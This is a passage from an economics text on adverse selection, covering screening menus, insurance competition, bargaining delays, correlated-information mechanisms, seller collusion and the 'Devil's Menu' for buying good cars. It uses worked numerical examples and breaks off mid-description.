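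Suppose a faulty house is worth $100,000 to its owner and a sound one $200,000, that half the houses are faulty, and that a buyer values any house at 20 percent more than its owner does. The average house is worth $180,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who offers everyone a single price high enough to attract the owners of sound houses loses money on average. With these figures, Mallick's menu offers a certain sale at $120,000 or a 20 percent chance of a sale at $200,000. The owner of a faulty house gains $20,000 on average from either, so he is willing to take the certain sale. The owners of sound houses take the 20 percent chance, so one sound house in five sells.

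Mallick asks which trades are possible, but leaves open what would earn the agent or the buyer the most. A profit-seeking buyer with linear payoffs still does no better with a menu than with the best single price, as in the example of the coin toss in the five towns. Asking for the high price must also carry a real penalty. If the owner of a faulty house can sell it elsewhere for $120,000 after failing to get $200,000, he risks nothing by trying. Mallick proves that having another place to sell can undo the sorting completely, so that only the worst houses sell.

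Delay has a similar effect, because an owner who sells later has the use of the item in the meantime. Let D be the value today of a dollar paid on the later date. The owner of an item worth c gains D × (P − c) from a later sale at price P, which equals his expected gain from a sale today at the same price that goes through with probability D. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a wait of about 14 years is equivalent to a 50 percent chance of selling today.

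A shorter delay can be enough if the owners of bad items are in more of a hurry. Suppose a town has 30 good cars and 10 bad ones, and the best single price earns the buyer $2,000. The owners of bad cars are short of cash and value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, while everyone else values it at 90 cents. The buyer offers $1,000 next year or $500 now. In today's money, she gains $270 on each good car and loses $300 on each bad one, for a total gain of $5,100. If both types of owner were equally patient, waiting would earn her no more than the best single price. Lester and colleagues mention several models in which different types sell at different times, but in those models buyers and sellers must first find each other, and no single buyer sets the timetable.

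### Inspections and warranties

The buyer can also make a payment depend on evidence about the item. Suppose that in the five towns, good cars always pass an inspection and 95 percent of bad cars fail it. She offers $1,000 for any car that its owner calls good and that passes, and $50 for any car that its owner admits is bad. The owner of a bad car who lies has a 5 percent chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $50 on average, so he does just as well by admitting it. She makes $15,000 on the good cars and $22,500 on the bad ones. The total of $37,500 is $7,500 more than she could make without inspections.

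She needs to inspect only the 50 cars whose owners call them good, so she could pay up to $150 for each inspection. But if the menu works, all 50 will pass, so she has to commit to inspecting them anyway.

A warranty relies on later evidence. Suppose 10 percent of good cars and 80 percent of bad ones break down within a year, and the buyer pays only for cars that are still running then. Ignoring interest, the owner of a good car needs a price of $1,111 to get $1,000 on average. The owner of a bad car would expect $222 at that price, far less than the $1,000 he could get without the warranty. Even $222 per bad car is too much in the five towns, because rents on 150 bad cars would total about $33,000 and the good cars bring her only $15,000.

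In theory, a deposit solves the problem. Each seller who calls his car good pays $286 at the sale and receives $1,429 if the car lasts the year. On average, the owner of a good car still gets $1,000 and the owner of a bad one gets nothing, so the rents disappear. But the sellers must be able to afford the deposit and must not mind the risk. They must also trust the buyer to look after the car, even though she saves $1,429 if it breaks down.

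Insurers can use a customer's accident record in much the same way. Dionne and colleagues describe a two-period model by Cooper and Hayes in which high-risk customers get full cover on fixed terms, while low-risk customers get better terms after a year without an accident and worse terms after a year with one. A high-risk customer who posed as low-risk would be more likely to face the worse terms. This makes it less expensive for the insurer to deter him, so it earns more than it would by repeating a one-year menu.

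In another model, by Dionne and Lasserre, customers state their own risk. They pay the premium for that risk as long as their average claims stay within a margin of error, and a penalty premium otherwise. The margin shrinks over time. The insurer does as well as if it could see everyone's risk, provided that the number of periods is unlimited and customers care as much about the future as the present. The insurer must also be able to commit to these terms for years.

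### How far the buyer exploits adverse selection

The merchant makes an average of $281 per barrel with the menu, compared with $419 if she could recognise good wine. Of the $138 difference, $122 goes to the owners of bad barrels as rents. The other $16 is lost because she leaves some good wine with winemakers who value it less than she does.

Her $281 is far more than the $50 she could make with a single price for whole barrels, but most of the gain comes from limiting the quantity. If she offered every winemaker $513 for 0.513 of a barrel, all of them would accept and she would make $256. Adding a second offer, and adjusting the first, lets her buy the rest of the bad wine for vinegar, which earns her only another $25. Similarly, in the insurance example, the best single policy with partial cover earns about $1,150 per customer, compared with $1,275 for the menu.

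The merchant profits because the owners of bad barrels are eager to sell, but she has to pay them for that eagerness. They are the only winemakers who gain, since the owners of good barrels get exactly what their wine was worth to them. A regulator who knew no more than the merchant could recover the lost $16 by making her buy 0.615 of each good barrel, but this would cut her profit by $16 and give the owners of bad barrels another $32. The textbook chapter therefore counts her menu as efficient given what she knows, because no other workable menu makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

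The rents depend on winemakers knowing how good their wine is before they sign. If the merchant contracted with them before the harvest, she could promise each winemaker $462 in return for 0.615 of his barrel if the wine was good and all of it if the wine was bad. A winemaker who did not mind risk would just break even on average, and she would make the full $419. But after a good harvest he would have to hand over wine worth $615 to him for $462, so she would need a court that could hold him to the contract.

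## What rival buyers and repeated offers do to a menu

The wine merchant's menu works because a winemaker who turns her down has no other buyer and never gets a better offer from her later. Most buyers have rivals, and few can commit to making no better offer later.

### Rival insurers

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market that any insurer can enter and in which each customer buys only one policy. The customers in the earlier insurance example each have $100,000 and would lose $64,000 in an accident. The probability of an accident is 1/2 for high risks and 1/4 for low risks. Suppose that 85 percent of customers are low risks and that everyone buys the same policy, which provides $35,000 of cover for $10,100. The average customer costs the insurer $10,063, so the insurer roughly breaks even.

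A rival can now offer $30,000 of cover for $8,300. Low risks prefer this policy because they are less likely to need the missing $5,000, while high risks prefer to keep their current policy. The rival makes $800 on each customer, and the first insurer is left with high risks who cost it $7,400 each. Some rival can do the same to any policy that both groups buy, so no such policy lasts.

If the market settles at all, it settles on two policies that each break even on their own customers. High risks get full cover for $32,000. Low risks would like full cover for $16,000, but high risks would buy that too. The low-risk policy is therefore limited to about $10,500 of cover, for a premium of $2,600, so that high risks won't switch to it. High risks gain nothing from this limit, since they would pay $32,000 even if there were no low risks. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that everyone could be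 at least as well off if high risks admitted to being high risks.

Even this pair of policies may not last. If 85 percent of customers are low risks, an insurer can bring back the shared policy of $35,000 for $10,100. Both groups prefer it to the pair, and it makes a small profit until a rival attracts the low risks away again. The market then has no equilibrium. In the example, this happens when low risks make up more than about 83.5 percent of customers, or more than about 77 percent if a newcomer can offer two policies at once and use the profit on one to cover a loss on the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz admitted that they had no simple intuitive explanation for the missing equilibrium, but suggested that a newcomer relies on what it can learn about customers from the existing policies and ignores that its own entry will drive those policies out.

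Rivals do not always give low risks better cover than a lone insurer would. The table assumes that a newcomer offers one policy.

| Share of low risks | Low risks' cover, lone insurer | Low risks' cover, rivals | High risks' premium for full cover, lone insurer | High risks' premium for full cover, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5,700 | $10,500 | $34,390 | $32,000 |
| 80% | $18,000 | $10,500 | $30,980 | $32,000 |
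| 85% | $30,000 | No equilibrium | $27,750 | No equilibrium |

When low risks are common, the lone insurer sells full cover to high risks at a loss. The low price keeps them from buying the low-risk policy, so the insurer can include more cover in that policy and earn enough from it to outweigh the loss. An insurer with rivals cannot keep this up, because another insurer would take its low risks and leave it with the unprofitable high risks.

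Later papers find equilibria in cases where Rothschild and Stiglitz found none. Farinha Luz (2014), in *Characterization and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance*, lets insurers choose between menus at random with fixed probabilities (mixed strategies). He finds exactly one equilibrium in which all insurers behave alike. It has the same outcome as Rothschild and Stiglitz's whenever theirs exists, and otherwise the insurers randomise over pairs of policies in which one subsidises the other. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018), in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, show that an equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can decide what information to disclose.

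Competition in menus is not inherently unstable. In *Bertrand Menu Competition* (2025), two firms post wages for workers of differing productivity, and the firms need only guard against workers posing as less productive than they are. Almost every worker then earns what he produces. The paper attributes the contrast with Rothschild and Stiglitz to adverse selection.

### Between one buyer and many

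Lester and colleagues treat the lone buyer and perfect competition as two ends of a scale, measured by π, the chance that a seller hears from two buyers instead of one. A buyer doesn't know whether she has a rival for a particular seller, so she has to choose a menu that does reasonably well in either case. Each buyer draws her menu at random from a range, so menus differ between buyers.

The wine example shows what is at stake. Suppose that every part of a good barrel is now equally valuable to the merchants, at $1,300 for the whole, while a bad barrel is still worth $200. A menu leaves the owner of a bad barrel with R dollars, and gives the owner of a good barrel S dollars more than the wine he sells is worth to him. For a share x of a good barrel, the merchant pays 1,000x + S. The owner of a bad barrel could take the same offer, so R must be at least 1,000x + S. The largest share she can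 buy is therefore

x = (R − S)/1,000.

Paying more for bad wine allows more trade in good wine, while paying more for good wine allows less. Competition raises both payments, R and S, so its effect on trade depends on which rises faster.

If more than 77 percent of the barrels are good, a lone merchant offers everyone $1,000. R is then $1,000, S is zero and all the good wine is sold, so competition cannot improve on this and may make it worse. Lester and colleagues find that when adverse selection is mild, as it is here, the total gain from trade is highest with a single buyer and falls steadily as π rises.

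If good barrels are less common, a lone merchant buys only bad wine at a price near zero. With a little competition, her profit comes mainly from the owners of bad barrels, so she raises R faster than S to keep them, and trade in good wine grows. Once competition is strong, most of the profit comes from good wine, so S rises faster than R and trade in good wine shrinks again. The total gain is therefore largest at an intermediate level of competition. Under perfect competition, R is $200, S is about $46 and each owner of a good barrel sells about 15 percent of it.

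Competition also affects whether buyers sort sellers. Buyers with enough market power typically offer both types of seller the same deal when adverse selection is mild, but buyers offer different deals when competition is strong or adverse selection is severe. So seeing only one kind of contract in a market doesn't show that hidden information is unimportant there. Giving buyers better information, such as a rough signal of quality, can reduce the total gain when adverse selection is mild or competition is strong.

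These results depend on quality mattering to the buyer. Lester and colleagues note that if a menu served only to extract more money from sellers, more competition would always raise the total gain.

### Several sellers, one purchase

A firm with a vacancy usually sees several applicants, and can make the terms it offers each one depend on who else has applied. *Competing mechanisms in markets for lemons* (Auster and Gottardi, 2019) lets each buyer announce any rule for setting terms in this way. Each seller then chooses a rule and picks at random one of the buyers who announced it. Each buyer wants one item but may meet several sellers or none.

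In equilibrium, all buyers announce the same rule, which gives priority to low-quality sellers. If even one seller with a low-quality item turns up, the buyer buys a low-quality item, however small the gain on low quality and however large the gain on high quality. As Auster and Gottardi (2017) explained in an earlier draft, a buyer always profits from attracting high-quality sellers too, as long as low-quality sellers keep their priority. This priority gives low-quality sellers a reason to be honest, because they would lose it by posing as high-quality. Buyers can achieve the same result with a series of auctions in which their maximum price rises from one auction to the next, so that low-quality sellers, who will accept less, sell first.

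Suppose there are as many buyers as sellers and three quarters of the sellers have bad cars. The owner of a bad car then has about a 70 percent chance of selling, and the owner of a good car has at most a 42 percent chance. With the prices from the five towns, this difference is too small to keep owners of bad cars honest. The owner of a bad car could expect about $420 by posing as the owner of a good one and at most $140 by being honest, because no buyer will pay more than $200 for a bad car. Buyers must therefore sometimes refuse to buy even when only owners of good cars have turned up. Auster and Gottardi find such rationing whenever adverse selection is severe.

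They also compare this market with one in which each buyer can deal with only one seller. Buyers there post one of two prices, and high-quality sellers go to the buyers posting the higher one. The total gain is usually smaller than under the priority rule. The exception is when high quality offers the larger gain and competition for high-quality sellers is weak enough that every meeting ends in a sale. In that case, giving priority to low quality means losing more valuable trades.

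### Selling to several buyers at once

Rothschild and Stiglitz called their assumption that a customer buys only one policy "objectionable". *Screening Under Competition* (2026) treats the assumption as natural for cars or hotel rooms, but not for coffee, since a customer can buy half his coffee from one shop and half from another.

Screening by quantity fails if sellers can split their goods among several buyers. Suppose rival merchants offer $200 for 15 percent of a good barrel or $200 for the whole of a bad one. The owner of a bad barrel can sell 15 percent of it to one merchant as good wine and the rest to another as bad wine, for a total of about $370, so a limit on how much one merchant will buy now costs him little.

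Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2009), in *Non-Exclusive Competition in the Market for Lemons*, study buyers who can offer any menu but cannot see or restrict a seller's other deals. All trade takes place at a single price, as in Akerlof's market, although the model does not impose one. Each seller sells either everything or nothing, and buyers make no profit. If the average barrel is worth more to a merchant than a good barrel is to its owner, all the wine sells at that average value; otherwise, only the bad wine sells.

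The single price survives because of offers that nobody takes up. Suppose three quarters of the barrels are good, so that every barrel sells for its average value of $1,025. A merchant offers $930 for nine tenths of a barrel, hoping to attract only the good ones. The owner of a good barrel would accept and keep a tenth worth $100 to him. The owner of a bad barrel would refuse if he could get nothing for the remaining tenth. But if other merchants will buy any amount at $1,025 a barrel, he can sell that tenth for $102.50, so he accepts too. The merchant then pays $930 for wine worth $922.50 on average. Attar and colleagues call such unused offers latent contracts, and show that every equilibrium needs infinitely many of them, because there are infinitely many ways to try to attract only the good sellers.

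The next table compares the three kinds of market, still assuming that every part of a good barrel is equally valuable.

| Share of good barrels | Good wine sold to a lone buyer | To rivals, one buyer per seller | To rivals, several buyers per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 15% | None |
| 75% | None | 15% | All |
| 80% | All | No equilibrium | All |

A rule limiting each seller to one buyer helps in the top row and does harm in the middle row. A regulator would need to know how common good wine is before imposing the rule.

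Offers from other buyers undermine a chance of no sale just as they undermine a limit on quantity. In Mallick's estate agent example, a 20 percent chance of a sale at $200,000 becomes worth $136,000 to the owner of a faulty house if he can fall back on $120,000 elsewhere. Every owner then asks for $200,000, but the average house is worth only $180,000 to a buyer, so nobody buys at that price. Lowering the 20 percent does not help, since even a tiny chance of $200,000 is better than none.

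With more than two types, only the worst houses sell if the lemons problem exists among the worst two types, the worst three, and so on. In each of these groups, the average house must be worth less to a buyer than the best house is to its owner. The condition fails if the lowest types are close in value. Suppose houses that their owners value at $100,000 and at $110,000 are equally common. The average of the two is worth $126,000 to a buyer, which is enough to persuade both owners to sell, so trade does not shrink to the worst houses.

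### The second offer

A lone buyer still has to compete with her own later offers. A car from the five towns is good with probability 1/4. If the buyer can make only one offer, she offers almost nothing and earns $150 on average. Suppose instead that she can make another offer next year, and both sides value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

The owners of bad cars cannot all accept $1 this year, because the buyer would then offer $1,000 for each remaining car next year, and waiting for that offer would be worth $900. But if they all refuse, waiting is pointless, because she learns nothing and again offers almost nothing next year.

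In equilibrium the owners of bad cars therefore choose at random, and each accepts with a probability of 0.9. On average, of 40 such cars, 27 bad ones sell this year, leaving 3 bad and 10 good. For those 13, an offer of $1,000 each would earn the buyer

10 × $300 − 3 × $800 = $600,

and an offer of almost nothing would earn 3 × $200, which is also $600. Since she is indifferent, she can choose at random too. She offers $1,000 about once in 900 times, which makes waiting worth exactly the $1 that the owners could have had this year. Her average profit is about $148 per car, so the second offer costs her about $2.

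The cost is small because the buyer's offer next year is her last. Deneckere and Liang (2006), in *Bargaining with Interdependent Values*, let her keep making offers forever. They find that when the time between offers is very short, bursts of agreement are followed by long periods in which almost nobody sells. Vincent (1989), in *Bargaining With Common Values*, had already found that long delays are likely, and that talks may break off even though both sides know a deal would benefit them.

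Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón (2022), in *Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons*, explain how to calculate the length of the standstill. It is twice the wait that would make the later price of $1,000 worth $200 today, the value of a bad car to the buyer. At an interest rate of 5 percent that wait is 33 years, so the standstill lasts 66 years and reduces the value of $1,000 to $40. Owners of bad cars will therefore accept $40 at the start. Of 40 cars, about 26 sell at that price, all of them bad, and the other 14 sell 66 years later at a price that leaves the buyer with no profit. In real life, the owner of a good car would keep it rather than wait 66 years to sell.

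Her average profit falls from $150 to $105 per car, and the total gain falls from $150 to $135, although she has far more chances to trade. This is an example of Deneckere and Liang's finding that repeated offers can produce a worse result than a single offer.

Menus of quantities are more exposed to this problem. The merchant from the previous section values the first bottles from each vineyard most, and her best menu earns $281 per barrel. If she can come back next year, she will know from the owners' choices which barrels are good. She will already have bought 0.487 of each good barrel and will be willing to pay $128 for another 0.128. The owner of a bad barrel can foresee this. By posing as the owner of a good one, he would get $487 now and $128 next year, together worth $603 today, so he wants $603 to be honest instead of $487. If she still sorts all the barrels in the first year, the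 extra rent is twice what she earns on the extra wine, and her profit falls to $267 per barrel.

Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón show that a buyer's profit can fall to zero as she makes ever more frequent offers for ever smaller amounts. Their buyer, too, values the first units most. She alternates between offering a low price for everything that is left, which only owners of bad items accept, and a high price for a small amount, which everyone accepts. With an indivisible good, the long standstill protects her profit because it makes owners of bad items willing to sell cheaply at the start. A buyer who can purchase a little at a time will not wait through a long standstill, so owners of bad items have less reason to sell cheaply. The merchant is outside their main case, in which the average first unit is worth less to the buyer than a good unit is to its owner, but she is also tempted to buy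 a little at a time instead of waiting. In an earlier draft, Gerardi and Maestri (2017) noted that their results also hold if the buyer proposes menus.

The merchant's menu was profitable because value declines from one unit to the next. If all units were equally valuable, the buyer would gain nothing by splitting her purchases, and would keep the profit that Deneckere and Liang's buyer makes.

Recent work looks at possible substitutes for commitment, though in markets where customers' willingness to pay is the only hidden information. *Digital Durable Goods Monopoly* (2025) studies products that cost nothing to copy and customers can freely discard. If both sides are patient enough, a seller who cannot commit may earn as much as one who can, or as little as if every customer were the least eager type, and the theory doesn't determine which.

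Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, considers a seller with many goods and one customer. Suppose each good is equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to the customer. If the seller negotiates over each good separately and can revise her offers quickly, the price falls to about $1. But the total value of 1,000 such goods is almost certain to be close to $2,000, so she can offer them all together for slightly less. Whitmeyer proves that the seller gets nearly the full value if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the two sides' patience. If she can revise her offers too often, the price falls back to $1 per good. The buyer in the five towns can also predict the total, but her 200 cars belong to 200 different owners, and each cares only about the payment for his own car.

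## The case for paying each seller according to what all sellers claim

The buyer in the five towns knows that 50 of the cars are good, and she can still use that total if she lets each owner's payment depend on what the other 199 say. If everyone else tells the truth, an owner who falsely claims to have a good car raises the number of such claims from 50 to 51. The single-price theorem assumes independent types, so it does not cover this scheme.

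Knowing the exact total is an extreme case. Often a buyer knows only that similar sellers tend to have similar goods, and in theory even that is enough. Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave conditions under which an uninformed seller can take the whole gain from trade. They worked out in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) exactly when a seller can earn as much from an auction as if she knew what each bidder would pay. The same reasoning applies to an uninformed buyer.

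### A bet on the neighbour's car

Two neighbours each own a car of the same model from the same factory batch. Each car is good with probability 1/2, and the two are of the same quality with probability 2/3. Good and bad cars are worth the same as in the five towns. The buyer offers $1 for any car its owner calls bad. If an owner calls his car good, she takes it either way, but she pays him $2,000 if his neighbour also says "good" and charges him $1,000 if his neighbour says "bad".

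If the neighbour is honest, the owner of a good car who says "good" can expect

2/3 × $2,000 − 1/3 × $1,000 = $1,000,

and the owner of a bad car who says "good" can expect

1/3 × $2,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $0.

The first gets exactly his reservation price, and the second does better by admitting the truth and taking the $1. The buyer makes almost $250 per car on average, which is the entire gain from trade. The best single price would earn her $100.

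The offer for a good car combines a price of $1,000 with a side bet, in which the owner wins $1,000 if his neighbour says "good" and loses $2,000 otherwise. The bet is fair to an owner who puts the chance of winning at 2/3, but costs one who puts it at 1/3 an average of $1,000. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, shows that the buyer can make the wrong bet as costly as she likes on average while the right one costs nothing. An owner's choice therefore reveals what he believes about his neighbour, and so what he knows about his own car.

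With more than two types, a bet of this kind exists for each type only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the others'. If owners of middling cars held beliefs exactly halfway between those of the other two groups, they would expect to lose money on any bet that both of those groups expected to lose money on.

Crémer and McLean also designed auctions in which honest bidding is best whatever the other bidders do. Nishimura (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*, gives an example with two bidders. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so it is already sensible to bid one's true value. Each bidder also receives a prize or pays a fine that depends only on his rival's bid, from a prize of 18 points if the rival bids 0 to a fine of 42 if the rival bids 40. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect his prize or fine, so honesty remains best. But bidders with high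 values expect their rivals to have high values too, so they expect larger fines, which take back what they would have gained from the auction.

### When the buyer knows the total

In one of the five towns, an owner can infer very little about a single neighbour's car from his own. A randomly chosen neighbour has a good car with probability 9/39 if the owner's car is good, and 10/39 if it is bad. To deter lying, a bet on this neighbour's claim alone would have to pay the owner $9,000 if the neighbour says "bad" and cost him $30,000 if the neighbour says "good". But the owner of a good car knows that exactly nine of his 39 neighbours have good cars, and the owner of a bad car knows that exactly ten do. A buyer who uses all the claims together therefore needs no large bets, because she can refuse to pay when they don't total ten good cars.

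Piketty applied this idea to taxes in *Implementation of First-Best Allocations via Generalized Tax Schedules* (1993). Suppose a government knows that four people in a group of ten are skilled, but not which four. It wants to tax each skilled person $30,000 and give each of the other six $20,000. If the tax depends only on a person's own income, a skilled person can work less and collect the $20,000. If it also depends on everyone else's income, the government can cancel the payments whenever more than six people have low incomes. A skilled person who works less would then be the seventh, and would not receive the $20,000.

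Gersbach and colleagues describe a version for the lemons market that they call the simple mechanism. Suppose the buyer in the five towns wants 20 good cars. She asks each of the 200 owners whether his car is high or low quality, then makes offers according to this table.

| Owner's claim | If at most 50 owners say "high" | If more than 50 say "high" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | $1,001 to 20 owners drawn at random, $1 to the rest | $0 |
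| "Low" | $1 | $1 |

Owners may refuse, but she must buy from everyone who accepts. The owner of a good car does best to say "high", since that gives him a chance to sell for a dollar more than the car is worth to him, and he can keep it otherwise. So all 50 owners of good cars say "high". If the owner of a bad car also says "high", there are at least 51 such claims, which is too many, whatever the other owners of bad cars say. He then gets nothing instead of $1.

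The buyer gets 20 good cars for $20,020 and 150 bad ones for $150. To get 20 good cars by buying every car in two towns at $1,000 each, she would have to spend $80,000. If she wanted all 50 good cars, she could use the same rules and make $44,800, only $50 less than if she could see each car's quality.

### One false claim

If a single owner of a bad car says "high", by mistake or out of malice, the buyer gets no good cars at all. He loses $1, and she loses the $5,980 she would have made on the 20 good cars. If each of the 150 owners of bad cars has a 1 percent chance of answering wrongly by accident, the purchase fails 78 percent of the time. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, it fails 14 percent of the time.

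The buyer will also be tempted to break her rule. After 51 claims, she knows that 50 of the 51 cars are good, and she could make $14,200 by paying $1,000 for each. Paying that price would still be profitable with as many as 18 false claims. But if owners expect her to give in, the owners of bad cars have a reason to lie, so the scheme requires her to commit fully to the rule.

Starting again after a failure doesn't help much because, as *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* points out, the prospect of a second round encourages owners of bad cars to lie in the first. Gersbach and colleagues consider two rounds, with the second held only if the first fails. An owner of a bad car who doesn't mind waiting can spoil the first round and still collect his $1 in the second. In one equilibrium he does this, and the buyer gets her cars one round late.

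If everyone knows that there is exactly one saboteur, the buyer can raise the limit to 51 claims and buy 21 cars instead of 20. But she has to get both the number of saboteurs and the number of good cars right. If she sets the limit at 50 and 51 cars are good, honest claims alone will exceed it.

If only 49 cars are good and the owners know this, one owner of a bad car can safely say "high" and have a 40 percent chance of getting $1,001. In one kind of equilibrium, exactly one owner of a bad car does this, but the 151 owners of bad cars are strangers and have no way to agree on which one. If they all lie with the same probability instead, about six of them lie on average and the purchase fails 98 percent of the time.

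Allowing a margin for error has the same drawback. With 50 good cars, a limit of 55 leaves room for five false claims. If the owners of bad cars again choose at random, about 13 of them lie, and the purchase almost always fails. The buyer could discourage lying by paying more than $1 to those who say "low", but she would have to pay it for 150 bad cars.

All this happens because the buyer can tell that someone has lied but not who. Larionov (2022), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, presents joint work with Pham, Yamashita and Zhu on a case where the designer can identify the liar. Each participant receives a signal that reveals nothing alone, but any two together reveal the truth. If one of four participants lies, the other three reports still agree, so the designer can ignore the liar's. Car owners who know only about their own cars can't check each other this way. Gersbach and colleagues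 instead divide the sellers into groups, so that a false claim counts against the liar's own group.

### Bets that sellers cannot afford

Crémer and McLean doubted that their result described real life, and Nishimura quotes them as calling it "counterfactual". One reason for doubt is the size of the bets. In the example of the two neighbours, let q be the probability that their cars have the same quality. Suppose the buyer wants the owner of a good car to receive $1,000 on average and a liar to receive nothing on average. He must then pay an owner who says "good" 1,000q/(2q − 1) dollars if the neighbour also says "good", and otherwise charge the owner 1,000(1 − q)/(2q − 1) dollars.

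| Chance that the cars match | Owner receives if his neighbour says "good" | Owner pays if his neighbour says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,125 | $125 |
| 67% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 55% | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| 51% | $25,500 | $24,500 |

In theory the buyer takes the whole gain from trade in every row, but few people would hand over a good car and risk owing another $24,500. An owner with $10,000 who judges his prospects by the average square root of his wealth would want about $48 extra to accept the bet in the 67 percent row and about $590 extra in the 55 percent row, which is almost twice the gain from trading a good car.

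If owners can't pay anything, the harshest penalty the buyer can impose is to pay nothing when the neighbour says "bad". Buying good cars is then worthwhile only if the chance of a match is above 77 percent, which is also the share of good cars needed to make a single price of $1,000 worthwhile. At 90 percent she makes $194 per car, compared with $250 with the full bets. At 67 percent she does best to buy only bad cars and make $100.

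Neeman credits Robert with the general result for auctions that a very weak link between bidders' types gains the seller very little if bidders are risk-averse or can pay only limited amounts. This objection has much less force when the link is strong, and it doesn't apply to the simple mechanism, which never requires an owner to pay.

### What sellers believe about each other

The bets also have to fit the owners' beliefs. Suppose the buyer sets her terms for a 67 percent chance of a match, but the owners think the chance is 60 percent. The owner of a good car then expects only $800 and refuses to take part, while the owner of a bad car expects $200 from lying, provided his neighbour answers honestly, so a small error brings adverse selection back. Nishimura relates this weakness to Robert Wilson's principle that trading rules should not rely too heavily on what everyone supposedly knows.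 He also cites work by Bikhchandani on bidders who look into each other's types. An owner of a bad car who finds out that his neighbour's car is good can lie and be sure of $2,000.

Neeman's own objection holds even if everyone's beliefs are correct and the buyer knows them. The bets reveal an owner's beliefs, which is useful only if owners with the same beliefs have the same kind of car. If they don't, the buyer must again offer a single price to all owners who share a belief. Suppose some owners had good cars from the batch but have since wrecked them. They are as confident about their neighbours' cars as the owners of good cars are, so the bet costs them nothing on average, and they collect $1,000 for a worthless car.

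Neeman works this out for a public good, such as a park, that people pay for voluntarily. Some people don't want it but have the same beliefs about others as those who do. If there is any chance of meeting such a person, full extraction is impossible, although the loss is small if the chance is small. With many people, the loss can be severe because the probability of providing the good falls towards zero.

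Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, note that full extraction looks typical if the number of types is fixed in advance, but argue that it looks exceptional if any mixture of two possible situations also counts as possible. Mixing even a few wrecked cars into the example prevents full extraction. Nishimura reports that Chen and Xiong reached the opposite conclusion using a different definition of "typical".

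Neeman's problem doesn't arise if all the owners know exactly how many cars are good. If the total is 50, anyone with a bad car, wrecked or not, knows that 50 of the others are good, and anyone with a good car knows that 49 are, so their beliefs must differ. The buyer no longer has to know how each owner judges his neighbours' cars, but she does have to know the exact total.

### Collusion

The two neighbours can make the buyer overpay by both always saying "good". Each then receives $2,000, so she pays $4,000 for two cars worth an average of $1,500 each to her. They don't need a binding agreement, because neither can gain by changing his answer alone, so always saying "good" is an equilibrium, just as honesty is.

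Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study the best scheme for a public good when participants have private information and can make side agreements. If collusion is impossible, even a tiny correlation between types lets the designer avoid paying any information rents. If participants can collude, a weak correlation helps the designer only a little. The designer has to accept some inefficiency to prevent side agreements, but it disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

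Other results are more favorable to the designer. Larionov cites a result by Che and Kim that a seller can protect the second-best auction against collusion even if bidders can pay each other. In his own model, a seller repeatedly holds auctions for the same bidders and can change the minimum bid each time. If everyone is patient enough, she can take almost the whole surplus by raising future minimum bids whenever someone abstains. This result assumes that all bidders follow the same strategy, which rules out schemes such as taking turns to win.

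Two sellers can also defeat the simple mechanism by colluding. The owner of a bad car pays the owner of a good car to say "low", and says "high" himself. The total stays at 50, so the buyer doesn't notice. The owner of the good car gives up a 40 percent chance of making $1, while the owner of the bad car gains a 40 percent chance of making $1,001.

But the owner of a bad car faces a lemons problem himself, because he has to pay a seller who wouldn't otherwise say "low" and he can't tell which sellers those are. The other 149 owners of bad cars were going to say "low" anyway and would gladly accept money for it. If he pays one of them, his own claim is the 51st and he gets nothing from the buyer.

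*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) shows how to create a lemons problem on purpose. In its example, a developer would make £10 million from a hotel and might bribe an auditor to destroy evidence against it. A regulator could prevent this by paying the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence. Instead, the regulator gives the developer and the auditor each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces the evidence and one number is at least twice the other, whoever has the larger number wins £10.1 million. This gap occurs half the time, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

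Suppose the auditor and the developer consider hiding the evidence and splitting the hotel profit equally. Anyone with a number above about 0.99 refuses, because they expect to win more than £5 million by doing so. Anyone still willing to split must have a lower number. That improves the odds of winning for people with numbers just below 0.99, so they refuse too, and this continues until nobody agrees to the deal.

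An arbitrator who collected both numbers could still arrange a profitable deal, so the final design also makes the required margin random. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that this blocks such deals too, at essentially the lowest possible cost. The regulator must make sure both people look at their numbers, since someone who hasn't looked has no reason to refuse a deal. He must also give them fake numbers to show around, so that neither can prove his real number to the other.

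## The Devil's Menu: prices that set groups of sellers against each other

One false claim ruins the simple mechanism because the buyer checks the claims against a single total for all five towns. If she checks them town by town instead, she can see which town a false claim came from and buy her good cars somewhere else.

The Devil's Menu of Gersbach and colleagues uses prices to set groups of sellers against each other. The buyer announces how many groups of sellers she will buy good items from, but not which groups, and she favours the groups that make the fewest false claims. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* had already set out nearly the same rules and prices for someone buying votes.

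### The rules

Suppose the buyer wants 20 good cars, which means all the good cars in two of the five towns. She proceeds in four steps.

1. She publishes the prices in the table below and asks every owner whether his car is high or low quality.
2. Each owner says "high", says "low" or stays out. He doesn't yet know which price he will get.
3. She gives each town a score, which is the number of "high" claims divided by the number of good cars it really has. She selects the two towns with the lowest scores and draws lots if there is a tie.
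4. Each owner learns his price and decides whether to sell.

| Owner's claim | His town is selected | His town is not selected |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | $1,001 | $1 |
| "Low" | $402 | $2 |

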